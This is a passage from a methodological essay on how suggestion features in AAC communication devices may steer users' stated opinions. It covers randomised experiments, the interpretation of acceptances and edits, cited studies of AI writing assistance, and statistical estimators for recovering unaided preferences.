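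We can't tell from the logs whether the steering changed what he said overall. He turned suggestions off on a camping trip with no phone signal, but messages from a campsite aren't a fair comparison for messages from a lab. If the app had hidden suggestions in a random 10% of his 6,564 messages, there would have been about 656 to compare with the rest. That would be enough to detect a change of about 6 percentage points in, for example, the share of messages that mention his research. Accepted text alone could have changed that share by at most about 2 points, because so few messages contained any, so the experiment would have detected steering only if he had also been imitating suggestions or dropping thoughts because of them.

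Weinberg and colleagues don't claim that his experience is typical. He helped design the app, wrote the model's instructions and types on a full keyboard, so rejecting a suggestion takes him little effort. The study is good evidence that logging and suggestions can affect a person in these ways, but it can't show how often they do.

### Withholding help from someone who needs it to speak

Randomly hiding suggestions slows some messages for a person who may already struggle to keep up with a conversation. If a suggestion disappears while they are answering a joke, they could miss their turn. But a device that never hides its suggestions could misrepresent its user's opinions for years without anyone being able to tell. A short experiment is justifiable if the user understands this trade-off and wants to know whether the device misrepresents them. It is much harder to justify if the data will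 mainly improve a product for other people.

Hiding suggestions causes the most difficulty for the users, and at the moments, where suggestions probably have the most influence. Frisch and colleagues note that people with ALS may want little prediction while their physical function is relatively strong, but whole sentences when they are tired or using a slower access method. Excluding tired users from tests that hide suggestions protects them, but developers then learn nothing about the messages most likely to need correcting. Developers should still exclude tired users who ask, and avoid applying results from rested users to them.

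The experiment should never include emergencies, medical appointments or calls that the user can't easily repeat. HeartSteps, for example, sent no exercise prompts when the phone's sensors indicated that someone might be driving, and participants could turn the prompts off for up to eight hours. AAC users should likewise be able to pause the experiment with a single selection, and to bring back a hidden suggestion immediately with another.

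Messages in which the user brings back the suggestion should still count as hidden. Moving them to the other group would leave the hidden group with only the messages the user was willing to type unaided. Counting them as hidden does make the display effect look smaller, though. If the user brings back a quarter of the hidden suggestions and then writes as usual, the share of favourable comments in the hidden group rises from 60 to 65%. Detecting the difference would then take about 86 such messages instead of 51.

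Briefly delaying suggestions is gentler on the user than hiding them. The device could randomly wait a few seconds before showing a suggestion and record what the user types in the meantime. At 8 words a minute, an eye-gaze user enters about two letters in three seconds, which might be enough to tell "too salty" from "delicious". A switch user needs about seven seconds per letter, so a delay long enough to be informative would be frustrating. Users might also learn to wait for the suggestion instead of typing, leaving the device nothing to record.

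A device that offers a choice of varied suggestions can collect evidence of a person's preferences without taking help away. It could show "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was too salty" together, in random order. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims (2006) use a similar method for search engines. They slightly change how results are presented, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top, and prove that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting relevance judgements are free of this bias.

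Suppose 75% of comments on the soup are favourable when praise is at the top of the list and 55% when criticism is. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, the user's preference for praise is then between 55 and 75%. This range may be closer to what the user would endorse, since both opinions take similar effort to express, but it doesn't estimate what they would type unaided. The method works badly when neither phrase fits, so the list should include an easy way to reject both.

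Developers could also run the experiment only in sessions that the user opts into, such as a relaxed evening with a friend who knows about it. Within each session the device should still choose at random which suggestions to hide, or the result would depend on when the user felt like typing. These sessions are less of a burden on the user, but people may be franker with a patient friend than with a busy carer, and less inclined to accept a phrase just to save time. For someone who types by switch, it is probably best to offer varied suggestions every day and hide suggestions only in these sessions. A person who types 30 words a minute can reasonably agree to lose a random tenth of their suggestions in ordinary use.

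## Interpreting acceptances, edits and rejections

Even when a device hides a tenth of its suggestions, most of its log records what the user did with visible ones. The simplest way to learn from those records is to count an acceptance as agreement, a rejection as disagreement and unedited text as correct. Any of these readings can be wrong, and how often depends heavily on how much time and effort the user would need to do something else.

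### Other causes of each action

| Action | What it may reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | Agreement with the text | Saving effort, politeness to the listener, tiredness, an accidental selection |
| Ignoring or dismissing it | Disagreement | Poor timing, not looking, the right content in the wrong tone |
| Leaving accepted text unedited | Satisfaction | The cost of editing, an unnoticed error, a conversation that has moved on |
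| Editing it | A preference for the new wording | New information, a change of mind, a different listener |
| Asking for other suggestions | Dislike of the current ones | Looking for ideas |

In the humour study by Weinberg and colleagues, the eye-gaze user typed all his comments himself, but his keyboard probably covered the suggestions. From the log alone, he would seem to have disliked every joke. Two other participants picked jokes and changed them slightly to make them more personal, so their edits probably meant that the jokes were nearly right.

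Users may want longer suggestions as they tire, so they may accept more of them, which can look like growing satisfaction. Frisch and colleagues suggest that a device could offer more long suggestions when users are tired. This would help users, but if acceptances rise between morning and evening, developers shouldn't conclude that the suggestions have improved.

With some devices, a recorded acceptance is partly an inference by the software. Frisch and colleagues describe Nomon, a system for people who operate a single switch, in which the user may have to press several times before one letter or word is probable enough for the software to select it. The log should therefore keep the individual presses as well as the selected word.

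### What it costs to disagree

Suppose a user has typed "The soup was" and the device offers "delicious, thank you". The table gives rough times for four responses, at typing speeds of 30 words a minute on a phone, 8 by eye gaze and 1.7 by switch. A word counts as five characters and each deletion as one selection.

| What the user does | Selections | Phone | Eye gaze | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
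| Accepts the suggestion | 1 | under 1 s | 2 s | 7 s |
| Ignores it and types "too salty" | 9 | 4 s | 14 s | 1 min |
| Ignores it and types "too salty, thank you" | 20 | 8 s | 30 s | 2 min 20 s |
| Accepts it, deletes it all and types "too salty, thank you" | 41 | 16 s | 1 min | 4 min 50 s |

A key that deletes whole words would shorten the time in the last row. The times are also calculated as if backspace takes as long as a letter, which wasn't the case in *An error-aware gaze-based keyboard by means of a hybrid BCI system*. That study calculated that people typing by eye gaze would save 2.7 seconds on a 29-second sentence if software erased their wrong letters for them. Those errors were ordinary typos of about one letter, and replacing text that states the wrong opinion takes much longer.

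Reading suggestions takes time too. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023), an early report on SpeakFaster, describes an eye-gaze user who paused to scan the phrase options for an average of about 13 seconds in scripted dialogue and 21 seconds in unscripted dialogue. For this user, the system added 5.2 seconds of extra work per word but saved 11.2 seconds of key presses. For phone typists, it added 1.7 seconds per word and saved only 1.4. A phone typist who ignores every suggestion may simply have found that reading them isn't worth the time.

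These costs affect how much developers can infer from each action. Suppose that 60% of the comments a person means to make are favourable, and that the device always suggests praise. In this invented example, a phone typist accepts the suggestion half the time when they agree with it and 5% of the time when they don't. A switch user accepts it 98% of the time when they agree and 50% of the time when they don't. By Bayes' rule,

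P(meant praise | accepted) = 0.6 × P(accepts | meant praise) / [0.6 × P(accepts | meant praise) + 0.4 × P(accepts | meant criticism)]

| | Phone typist | Switch user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an acceptance reflects intended praise | 94% | 75% |
| Chance that a rejection reflects intended criticism | 56% | 94% |

The phone typist's acceptances are strong evidence and their rejections are weak evidence. The reverse is true for the switch user, because hardly anyone would spend a minute typing something they could have said with a single selection. A system that gives acceptances and rejections the same weight for everybody will misjudge at least one of these people. The switch user's rejections are this informative only if they saw the suggestion, so it is worth checking that nothing on the screen covers it.

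### People who approve text that misrepresents them

People also leave text alone when editing is easy. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied writers who had ordinary keyboards and had already written their own version. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then choose which version they would use to explain their view to someone.

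The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. They strictly preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%. Saving effort doesn't explain the choice, since both versions already existed. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

The writers gave the AI's text very favorable feedback. They barely edited it, chose it over their own and said it was closer to what they thought. But a separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they read the AI versions. They also rated those paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. The AI versions included all the writers' edits, and the figures leave out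 cases where a writer preferred their own text.

Perceived confidence rose most with AI for writers whose own paragraphs sounded hesitant. A writer whose own paragraph was at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while one at the 90th gained 2.6. This makes it harder to learn how strongly people hold a preference, because people with mild and firm opinions end up sounding more alike.

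Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate. Improved expression therefore can't account for all of the shift, though an AI paragraph that makes people sound surer could sometimes be more faithful than their own, because many people express their views poorly in writing.

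The writers didn't want some of these changes. On a scale where 50 is neutral, they rated the idea of AI making their writing clearer at 80.8 on average, but rated AI making their political stance seem more extreme at only 35.0. They had still approved paragraphs that did both.

To find out whether people approve such text because they don't know about the effect, the researchers ran a second study with 669 writers. Before editing and again before choosing, some had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no detectable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Without a warning, people edited the text 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time.

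Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems right for ignorance of the general risk, but a general warning doesn't tell writers whether a particular paragraph is more extreme than their own views. Showing the reader's likely impression next to the writer's own rating, such as "you said 65, this sounds like 80", might help more, but the study didn't test this.

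### A repair that made the text less popular

In a third study, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the AI from exaggerating people's opinions. They first added 113 words to the model's instructions, describing the problem and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. The AI paragraphs still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 points without the extra instructions, and the difference could be due to chance.

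The researchers then used two reward models trained on the ratings from the main study. One predicts where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it). The other predicts, from the writer's list of reasons, where readers would place the paragraph that the writer would have produced alone. For each draft, the software calculates the difference in extremity:

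δ = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own text − 50|

If the writer's own text would score 70, a draft that scores 82 has δ = 32 − 20 = 12 and is too extreme. A draft that scores 66 has δ = 16 − 20 = −4 and is slightly too moderate. The AI wrote ten drafts and the software picked the one with the smallest difference, penalizing exaggeration more heavily than toning down. This method, called reranking, reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 to 3.4 points.

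Reranking also made the text less popular. Writers strictly preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases with reranking, compared with 58.9% without it. This is probably because the less extreme drafts also lost some of what people liked. AI's boost to the writer's apparent confidence shrank by 27%, and its boost to clarity shrank by about as much. In readers' ratings, extremity correlated with both confidence (0.60) and clarity (0.52).

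A company that tested both versions and kept the one users preferred would therefore have kept the one that misrepresented them more. Preference is a poor test of fidelity because people want more from a text than to sound like themselves. They may also want others to take them seriously, and AI can help with that. In a fourth study, readers divided 20 pence between themselves and a paragraph's writer, knowing that the writer would receive three times the amount they gave and could return some. They entrusted about 1.6 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs, and the difference was largest for the paragraphs that changed readers' impressions most.

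It is legitimate to want to sound clear and credible, and if the target is a message the person endorses, a developer shouldn't remove those qualities for the sake of purity. But a user can approve a sentence without holding the opinion in it, or without holding it as strongly as the sentence suggests, as the joke about pineapple on pizza illustrated.

The participants were writing about politics for a survey, with little at stake. Someone describing chest pain to a doctor would probably read the draft more carefully. AAC users may also care more about wording that will be spoken for them, but each correction takes them more effort, so they wouldn't necessarily edit more than 23% of drafts.

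### When people don't recognise their own choices

An experiment on AI training data suggests that users would often give unreliable answers if a developer tried to settle doubtful cases by showing them an old choice and asking about it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to read pairs of AI responses and choose the better one in each, a standard task for training chat assistants. Each person judged 20 pairs. After four of these, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain their choice.

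The annotators didn't report 91% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of all swaps, they justified the choice with details from the response they had rejected. In 34.5%, they didn't mention a mistake, but their reasons matched their original choice, so they still remembered something about it. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either response.

Users see a visible suggestion before they select it, so they can refuse it, and the log correctly records what they selected. In the covert swap, the experimenter gave the annotators false information about their own choice. The annotators were also comparing unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake, whereas a person knows more about something like their own lunch. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how often an AAC user would miss an unwanted suggestion.

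The result is more relevant to reviewing messages later. A page with the text "Yesterday you said the soup was delicious. Did you mean that?" resembles the page in the experiment, because it shows one version and presents it as the user's choice. Showing several versions, with none marked as the original, would be a better test. With the user's agreement, developers could also include a few altered messages to find out how often the user notices.

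Wu also tested how wrong choices in the training data affect two reward models by randomly reversing some of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons. With 10% reversed, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on an unaltered test set. With 30% reversed, it lost 4.5 points. The gap between its scores for the better and worse responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

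Accuracy changes so little because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p, and a fraction s of the labels are reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With p = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the share falls to 0.82. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead drops from 2.2 to 1.5. Random reversals can put B ahead only if they affect more than half of the labels.

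Suggestions push choices in one direction, so they can do more damage than a larger number of random errors. If a person means to praise the food in 40% of their comments and complain in the rest, and suggested praise replaces a quarter of the complaints, the log contains 55% praise (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25). Only 15% of the comments have changed, yet the person now seems to like the food more often than not. The experiment with random reversals is therefore reassuring about random errors, but not about errors caused by suggestions.

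Even in that experiment, it mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. People probably let a suggestion stand most readily when their preference is mild, which is when comparisons are close.

### Whether behaviour is better than asking

Some researchers respond to such problems by trusting what people do over what they say. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to choose, from pairs of situations, the one in which they would rather have AI draft the reply. The 16 situations varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 comparisons, for a total of 750.

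The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to score how much people wanted help in each situation. The scores correlated with effort at 0.597 and with urgency at about zero. But when the participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. In final written reflections, 66% mentioned urgency, although it had appeared in only about 20% of the reasons they gave at the time.

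Lai and colleagues then compared simple rules for predicting the choices:

| Weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From stated rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| From choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The researchers call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. The participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, so they erred more by overrating urgency than by overlooking effort. The last rule beat the first by 3.6 points, or 27 choices out of 750, and the researchers derived the last rule's weights from the same 750 choices. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody was writing a real email.

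Lai and colleagues recommend that writing assistants learn from which suggestions people accept and override, rather than from settings or surveys. This is reasonable advice for deciding when to offer help, which is what they studied. But their main finding, that people want help mainly when writing takes effort, is a reason not to use acceptances to learn opinions. If this holds, people will also tend to accept more suggestions when writing takes effort, whatever the suggestions say. This would apply nearly all the time to someone who types by switch.

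Neither source is better for every purpose. People are poor judges of why they chose something, but they can usually report what they thought of it, such as whether a soup was too salty.

### Inferring preferences from edits

Edits seem more informative than acceptances because the user has taken the trouble to change something. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that turns edits into written descriptions of what a person likes.

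1. Find the past situations most similar to this one, and retrieve the description stored with each, such as "short, informal, no closing".
2. Ask a language model to merge these into one description and write a draft that fits it.
3. Let the user edit the draft, then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions.
4. If there are more than a set number, ask the language model which preference would explain them. Otherwise, keep the description that produced the draft.
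5. Store the description for next time.

CIPHER assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit, and that a draft with few or no edits has satisfied that preference. In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated the user. It checked whether each draft met a preset preference and edited the draft only if it didn't. In these tests, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing.

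Less editing didn't always mean a better understanding of the user. The version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits to emails identified the right preference 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version scored 49% but needed about 50% more edits. The results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the two versions is uncertain. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a falling edit count means the stored descriptions of a user's preferences are right.

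The assumption about unedited drafts fits real behaviour poorly. GPT-4 never left a bad draft unedited because of fatigue or a waiting listener, whereas the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues left 77% of drafts unedited and approved many that exaggerated their views. On an AAC device, CIPHER could suggest praise for the soup, receive no edits, store "likes to praise food" and suggest more praise the next day. Storing nothing when the user makes no edits would be safer, but the system would learn more slowly.

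Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use the same kind of data to retrain the model itself. They point out that one edit provides three kinds of evidence. The edited text is an example to copy, it is the winner in a comparison with the original draft, and the amount of editing is a penalty to reduce. They assume that people edit because the draft is deficient, and express this in what they call the balance equation:

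(chance of editing A into B) / (chance of editing B into A) = (ideal chance of B) / (ideal chance of A)

Suppose a user's ideal device would thank the cook three times as often as not. The equation then implies that the user is three times as likely to add thanks when they're missing as to remove them when they're present. The rates could be 30% and 10%, or 3% and 1% for someone who rarely edits. The assumption therefore allows for a general reluctance to edit, unlike CIPHER's.

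Inferring a preference from how often a user makes opposite edits fails when one edit is easier than the other. Adding ", thank you" takes someone who types with a switch 11 selections, or more than a minute, while removing it might take one or two with a key that deletes whole words. If this user adds thanks 5% of the time when they are missing and deletes them 10% of the time when they are present, comparing the rates gives a two-to-one preference for leaving them out, even if the user prefers to be polite. Developers could reduce this error by offering "add thanks" and "remove thanks" buttons that take equal effort.

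Misra and colleagues also simulated "weak" users, who correct only some of a draft's faults at a time. Copying their edited text worked badly. On the summary task, later drafts needed 0.93 edits per word after training on weak users' edits, compared with 0.95 before any training and 0.54 after training on thorough users' edits. Treating the edited text as the winner of a comparison worked better with weak users (0.83), but with thorough users it was worse than no training (1.08). No single method was best in every setting. The simulated weak users chose which faults to correct at random, but a tired AAC user will probably skip the ones that take longest to fix.

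Real users also make edits because they know something the system doesn't, which these simulations leave out. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed notes from 30,000 medical appointments that AI had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the information given to the model didn't support. For example, a doctor might have added a recent test result. If a model learns to produce such additions without the information behind them, it learns to make things up.

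To test this, the researchers built a public dataset in which GPT-5.5 imitated clinicians' edits to hospital summaries, using details from real clinicians' summaries. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy.

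Filtering edits by cause is a sound idea for AAC as well. If a user changes "The soup was delicious" to "The soup was cold because the lift broke", they are mostly giving news about the day. But the filter is least reliable at the distinction a personal device needs most, between edits that reflect one person's taste and edits that would improve the text for anyone. When Jeong and colleagues used their software to make this distinction in clinicians' edits to summaries, it agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts themselves were unanimous on just 16. Asking the user "always, or just this time?" after an occasional edit would be more dependable, and takes one selection.

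### Learning a direction from repeated corrections

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from corrections without writing a description of the user or retraining the model. The method uses conversations in which users ask for changes to an answer, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation".

While a language model produces text, it represents each word fragment internally as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each past conversation s, UPSHIFT takes the hidden states for the first answer and for the answer after the user's feedback, and subtracts one from the other:

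d(s) = h(after feedback) − h(first answer)

It then averages these differences over all the user's conversations to get a single direction, v. The idea is that details about particular topics will mostly cancel out, while a change that the user requests again and again will remain. For a new question, the software adds a small multiple of v to the model's hidden state, z, as it produces the answer:

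new state = z + αv

The number α controls the strength of the effect. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary model, and a negative value pushes the answer the opposite way.

Wang and colleagues assume that when people give feedback, they are on average trying to get a more satisfying answer than the last one. They call this the implicit-preference hypothesis. Individual requests can be exceptions, because someone may change the subject or correct a fact.

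The test of the method used 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user had 60 conversations with the model, and an AI judge that could see the profile then compared answers on new topics. The best setting raised the smaller model's average Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses, from 1364.0 to 1605.2. A gap that size corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

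Much of that gain may not come from personalization. In a test with just five target users, steering the model with a user's own direction scored only 32 to 72 points higher than steering it with other users' directions, which corresponds to winning 55 to 60% of the time. This suggests that UPSHIFT partly learns what most people ask for, such as more detail or a clearer answer, and adds a smaller adjustment for the individual.

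The hypothesis is more plausible than CIPHER's assumption because it doesn't depend on what a lack of feedback means. Someone who spends a minute typing "less cheerful" by eye gaze almost certainly wants a less cheerful answer. But UPSHIFT learns only from conversations that contain feedback, so it learns least about the people who find feedback hardest to give. If a switch user objects only to serious errors, the average will reflect those errors and miss the mild exaggerations the user lets pass every day.

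A request can also cause unwanted changes. In the ratings collected by Röttger and colleagues, writers who seemed more confident also tended to seem more extreme. If a user often asks for firmer wording, the direction UPSHIFT learns could make their opinions sound stronger too, and the user might well approve the result. Developers would have to compare the opinions in the steered text with opinions the user gave separately, because further feedback on the text might not expose the problem.

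## Estimating preferences with the suggestions' effect removed

A single acceptance is unreliable evidence of what someone wants, but developers can often estimate a person's overall preference from many messages. The estimate depends on which messages they count and how much weight they give each one. In the running example, the device always suggests praise for the food. The table covers 100 comments written with that suggestion visible.

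| | Accepts the suggested praise | Types the comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to praise | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Means to criticise | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All comments | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The log contains 80 favourable comments, including 20 suggestions that users accepted against their intention. These 20 look exactly like the 42 that users accepted sincerely. Developers want to recover the intended 60% from the logged 80%.

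For simplicity, we assume that the user says what they mean whenever the suggestion is hidden. If a user skips compliments to save typing, methods that rely on hidden suggestions would recover the share of praise the user writes unaided rather than the share they prefer.

### Discarding accepted text

Deleting every suggestion the user accepted and learning only from what they typed overcorrects in the example. It leaves 18 compliments and 20 complaints, so the estimate is 18 / 38, or 47%, which suggests that the user dislikes the food more often than not. This estimate is 13 points too low, whereas the one from the full log was 20 points too high.

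Deleting accepted text overcorrects because people accept a suggestion more readily when they agree with it. This user accepted suggested praise 70% of the time when they liked the food and 50% of the time when they didn't, so deletion removes a larger share of the sincere compliments than of the intended complaints. Deletion would give the right answer only if the user accepted praise equally often whether or not they liked the food.

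The error can be much larger for people who type slowly. The switch user in the earlier example accepts nearly all the praise they agree with and half of the rest. In 100 messages, they type about one compliment and 20 complaints, so their typed text is about 6% favourable even though they like most of their meals. The phone typist accepts far fewer suggestions, and their typed text is 44% favourable.

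Deleting accepted suggestions can also leave very little text. Arnold reports that in one experiment with phrase suggestions, writers entered 3,745 of their 5,125 words by accepting suggestions. Deleting those words would remove 73% of the text and leave many sentences incomplete. It would also miss words that users typed themselves in imitation of a suggestion, such as "tasty" after reading "delicious".

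A less drastic approach keeps the assisted text and adds text that people wrote without help. Rajan, Verma and Liu (2025), in *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete*, did this for the search box of an online shop. They took complete queries from searches where autocomplete wasn't active, cut each one short at a realistic point, and trained a model to rank the full query above other completions. They scored the model by how high it ranked the right query and compared it with the shop's existing ranking system.

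| Training data | Change in score on autocomplete logs | Change in score on general search logs |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete logs only | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Added queries only | −2.7% | +1.2% |
| Half of each | +0.6% | +0.2% |

A developer who tested only on autocomplete logs would have picked the first row, because a model trained on influenced choices predicts other influenced choices well. Mixing the data is a practical compromise, but there is no reason to expect a half-and-half mixture to match what people want. Rajan and colleagues go too far in describing the added queries as unbiased user intent. They acknowledge that people may bypass autocomplete when typing something short or pasting something long, so these searches may differ from the rest in other ways.

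Averaging only the messages for which the device randomly hid suggestions avoids this problem. This also discards most of the log, but the discarded messages are chosen at random, regardless of whether the user agreed with the suggestion.

### Weighting when the chance of hiding varies

A plain average of the messages written with suggestions hidden is wrong if the device hides suggestions more often in some situations than in others. Suppose a user writes 500 comments about meals at home and 500 about lunches at a day clinic. The user means to be favourable 70% of the time at home and 50% at the clinic, so the true average is 60%. Because people at the clinic have less time to wait, the device hides only 5% of suggestions there and 20% at home.

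| | Messages | Hidden | Favourable among hidden | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 500 | 100 | 70 | 5 | 500 |
| Clinic | 500 | 25 | 12.5 | 20 | 500 |

The 12.5 is the average developers would get if they repeated the experiment many times. The plain average is 82.5 / 125, or 66%, because four-fifths of the hidden-suggestion messages come from home, where the food is better.

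Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each message in proportion to how many similar ones it stands for. At home the device hides one suggestion in five, so each hidden-suggestion message stands for five. At the clinic each stands for twenty. The estimate is

Σ (y / q) / Σ (1 / q)

where the sums cover the messages with hidden suggestions, y is 1 for a favourable comment and 0 for an unfavourable one, and q is the chance that the device would hide the suggestion in that situation. This chance is one minus the display probability, which is why the device needs to record it. In the example, the estimate is (70 × 5 + 12.5 × 20) / 1,000 = 60%.

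Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which applies the same weighting to tests of language models, reports a standard measure of the loss called the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 125 messages in the example, this is 1,000² / 12,500 = 80. The weighted estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 80 messages, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

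The estimate becomes unstable when the chance of hiding is tiny. If the device hid only 0.5% of suggestions at the clinic, developers would expect to get two or three messages with hidden suggestions from there, each with a weight of 200. With two, the estimate would be 83% if both were compliments and 39% if both were complaints. The effective sample size would fall to about 10, although the log would contain 102 messages with hidden suggestions. There would also be an 8% chance of getting none from the clinic, in which case the estimate would come from home alone and the calculation would not show that clinic messages were missing. If the device never hides suggestions in some situation, such as an emergency, no weighting can make the result apply there.

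A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but somewhat less accurate on average. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size in the original example rises from 80 to about 113, but the estimate becomes 63%, halfway back to the uncorrected 66%. Developers who use a cap should report the estimate under several caps.

Another remedy is a doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with a model that predicts what the user would write unaided. It averages the predictions over all 1,000 messages, then corrects that average using the messages written with suggestions hidden. If the model predicts 80% praise at home and 60% at the clinic, the average prediction is 70%. The messages written with suggestions hidden are 10 points less favourable than predicted in both places, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The method works if either the predictions are good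 or the probabilities of hiding suggestions are right. If the device records those probabilities, the estimate is therefore right on average even when the model is bad.

Estimating the probabilities afterwards works less well. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection* used the number of steps in the task to estimate how likely each test case was to be included. It also had results for the full set of cases to check the correction against. Weighting removed 23% of the error with one estimation method and 34% with another.

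### Suggestions that appear only once

Developers cannot avoid small probabilities when they estimate the effect of a particular sentence from a language model. If a sentence has ten words and the model gives each a probability of 0.3, the sentence has a probability of about six in a million. Its weight would be about 170,000, and the device may never produce it again.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording a second suggestion that the system could have displayed but didn't, along with the relative probability of the two. Suppose the system displays a compliment that had a probability of six in a million, and the alternative was a complaint with a probability of two in a million. Given that the system displayed one of the two, there was a 75% chance that it would be the compliment. The weights are then 1.33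 for the compliment and 4 for the complaint, which are easy to work with.

Developers can collect many such pairs, each used only once, and compare what people wrote after seeing the compliment with what they wrote after seeing the complaint. The comparison is fair even if hidden factors, such as the user's mood, influenced which pair the model produced, because which of the two the user saw was random. If the software doesn't report its probabilities, developers can repeatedly run the same version of the model, with the same settings, on the same text and count how often it produces praise.

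This method estimates the effect of praise as the device words it, so if the device's compliments are shorter than its complaints, the estimate includes the effect of length. The method also compares one suggestion with another, so it doesn't show what the user would have written without a suggestion. It is good for finding which suggestions have the most influence, but developers still have to hide some suggestions to recover unaided preferences.

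### A choice model with a term for being shown

Weighting uses only the messages with hidden suggestions to estimate the preference, which is wasteful when 90% of the log has visible ones. A choice model can use both. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula by adding a bonus, b, to the score of any option on the screen:

P(writes option i) = exp(u_i + b·shown_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k + b·shown_k)

Here u_i measures how much the person favours saying i, and shown_i is 1 if the device displays it and 0 otherwise. The sum covers everything the person might say, including options that the device doesn't display. With only praise and criticism to choose from, the example gives

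suggestion hidden: u_praise − u_criticism = ln(60 / 40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

praise visible: u_praise + b − u_criticism = ln(80 / 20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

b = ln 4 − ln 1.5 ≈ 0.98

Showing the praise therefore multiplies the odds that the user writes it by about 2.7. If developers only had data from times when suggestions were visible, they would know only that the preference and the bonus add up to 1.39.

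### Borrowing the display term from other people

The choice model helps most with people who have written little. Suppose a new user has written 50 comments, all with suggestions of praise visible, and 45 are favourable, so the odds of praise are 9 to 1. If other users' data give an estimate of 0.98 for b, developers can divide these odds by 2.7 and estimate that the person would praise the food 77% of the time unaided. They don't have to hide suggestions from this user, which matters if doing so would be a serious burden.

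The estimate depends on the assumption that this person responds to suggestions like everyone else. It would be 88% if their own b were 0.2 and 55% if their b were 2. We couldn't tell which value is right from fifty comments, or even 5,000, if praise was visible every time.

Suggestions probably affect people who type at different speeds by very different amounts. The phone typist and the switch user from the earlier example both mean to praise the food 60% of the time. The phone typist's log is 62% favourable, which gives a b of 0.08, and the switch user's log is 80% favourable, which gives 0.98. If developers used the average, 0.53, for both, they would estimate 49% for the phone typist and 70% for the switch user, a 21-point difference between two people with the same preference.

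A better approach, known as partial pooling, gives each person their own b but pulls it towards the average for similar users. The weight on a person's own data is

V / (V + s²)

where V is how much b varies between people (its variance) and s is the standard error of this person's own estimate. If b has a standard deviation of 0.5 across users, someone like the user in the main example, with 1,000 comments and a tenth of the suggestions hidden, gets a weight of 84% on their own data. With 100 comments, the weight is 34%. Developers should pool people who use the same access method, and a user who types by switch on bad days and by eye gaze on good ones may need two values.

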